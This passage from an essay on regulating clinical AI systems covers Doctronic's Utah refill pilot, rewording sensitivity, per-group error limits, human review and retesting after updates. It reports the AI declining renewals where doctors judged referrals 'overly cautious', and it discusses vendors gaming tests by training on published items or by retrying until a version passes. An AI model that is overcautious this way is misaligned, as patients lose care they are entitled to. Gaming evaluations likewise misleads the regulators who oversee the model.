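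In the second phase, the limit that can be put on the harm rate depends on how many renewals doctors read. Reviewing all 1,000 without finding harm would support "below 0.3%". But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. A sample of 100 would support only "below 3%", a weaker limit than the first phase's.

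The early results also show why a regulator has to track referrals. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined the other 28%, and doctors called 31% of the clinical referrals "overly cautious". That could be as many as 9 unnecessary referrals per 100 requests. The state tracks both agreement and referrals, so it would notice if Doctronic raised its agreement rate by sending more patients to a doctor. Doctronic's own doctors made these judgments, though the state has started an independent review.

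Agreement rates don't measure sensitivity to wording, because the system sees each patient's request in only one wording. Utah could also test for this sensitivity at little expense by having the company run a reworded copy of each request in the background.

### Ten thousand messages a day

The volume of messages matters as much as the error rate, and any cap on errors has to apply to each group of users separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's model answers 10,000 messages a day, and 2,000 of them are in a style, such as all lower case, that adds 4 harmful errors per 100 messages. That makes 80 extra harmful errors a day. The rate across all 10,000 messages is 0.8%, so the model would pass a 1% cap on these errors, even though the rate among people who write in that style is 4%.

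Staff can catch some of these errors. The next table assumes that they catch half of the errors in the answers they read.

| Answers that staff check | Answers read per day | Extra errors caught | Extra errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| A random tenth | 1,000 | 4 | 76 |
| Only messages in the risky style | 2,000 | 40 | 40 |

A random sample is useful for estimating the error rate but does little to protect patients. At two minutes per answer, checking every answer would take 333 hours of work a day. Checking only the risky style would take 67 hours and catch as many of the extra errors.

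The assumption that staff catch half the errors may be optimistic, because people often accept a computer's suggestion without much thought, a habit called automation bias. If they caught only a quarter, 60 errors would remain. *CardioBench* (2026), a test of models on heart care, recommends measuring automation bias and the share of errors that clinicians catch, as well as the model's score.

The hospital can also set the limit from the amount of harm it is willing to accept. If it tolerates 4 extra harmful errors a day and has no review, the limit for the risky style is 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%, and proving that the model meets it takes 1,500 test cases in that style without such an error. If staff catch half of these errors, the limit rises to 0.4% and 750 cases are enough. A limit set this way is easier to defend than a round number taken from a research paper, such as the 2 points in JudgeSense,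 because anyone can see which value judgement it rests on, though patients may reasonably object to accepting 4 errors a day.

### Testing the whole system

Since review can halve the harm, testing the model alone doesn't accurately measure the harm from the product. Other parts of the system matter too. Software that corrects spelling before the model reads a message might remove most of the 80 errors, while an agent harness like the one in the JudgeSense experiment can make a consistent model erratic.

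The version of the model matters as well. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared models' medical answers in Hausa, a West African language. A leading model gave advice consistent with national guidelines, but the smaller models that clinics with few resources can run did not. The study covered only 128 responses on three conditions, but it sensibly recommends testing the model in the size, compression and language that people will use.

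A test of the whole system can hide a bad component. Under the Uniform Guidelines, agencies usually don't examine the separate steps of a hiring process if the final result shows no adverse impact. A hospital that did the same might approve a poor model because attentive nurses corrected it during the trial, and discover the problem only when nurses were too busy to catch its errors. The hospital should also record the model's answers before anyone corrects them and set a limit for those.

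### Who should choose the perturbations?

The result depends largely on which rewordings are tested. In the *PSF-Med* tests, replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", flipped 6–8% of answers. Changing "Is there X?" to a form such as "Is there any sign of X?" flipped 25–35%. A vendor could meet a 10% cap on flipped answers by testing only synonyms. It could also fairly object to the second kind of change, because a radiologist might see some sign of a mass without being willing to say there is one.

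Neither vendors nor their critics should choose the test messages alone. For bank models, the Federal Reserve describes "effective challenge" by experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing to force changes. A hospital could give that role to clinicians and patients who don't work for the vendor. They would collect real messages, including some from people with limited English, and confirm that rewording each one doesn't change the correct answer.

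A regulator could reasonably publish the types of change it tests and how often each occurs in real messages, but draw new messages for every test. If it published the exact test messages, vendors would train on them and a low flip rate would mean little, but keeping everything secret would prevent vendors from preparing for legitimate requirements. The regulator should also set the maximum flip rate, the number of cases and how to count refusals before anyone sees a result.

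### When does an update need a new test?

Any change that could affect the answers calls for some retesting, including a new version of the model, new instructions, a different temperature, a new set of reference documents, or a move to another language or group of patients. The Federal Reserve's guidance for conventional bank models similarly ties the timing of validation partly to how often and how much a model changes. Even a well-meant adjustment calls for retesting. After the system was found to be overly cautious, one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. After such a change, the doctors' 91% agreement rate would describe the old settings.

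A full test after every small change would be expensive, so a deployer could start with a smaller one. If an update raised the rate of harmful flips to 2%, a fresh set of 300 cases would almost certainly reveal it, but would miss a rise to only 0.5% about 22% of the time. A minor change to the instructions might need only the smaller test, but a new model should go through the full one.

*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* proposes turning each newly discovered failure into a permanent test, and gives the example of an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy. This is a good way to stop old faults from returning, but it can't show that the overall failure rate is low, because the developers have already fixed the system on those cases.

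A vendor that can retake a test may eventually pass by chance. A model that changes its answer because of irrelevant details in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without doing so. If a vendor tries 20 slightly different versions with the same 1% rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A regulator should require vendors to report every attempt and ask for a larger test after each failure.

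A rule that allows each update to be 1 point worse than the previous version could allow the system to become 5 points worse over five updates. The regulator or deployer should therefore hold each new version to the original limit, or compare it with the human process that the first version replaced.

None of this works if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone. A hospital can ask for notice in the contract, and it can also check by sending the same few hundred messages every night and comparing the answers with stored ones. If the share of answers that differ rises well above the repeat baseline, something has changed, and the hospital should return to full staff review until it has retested the system.
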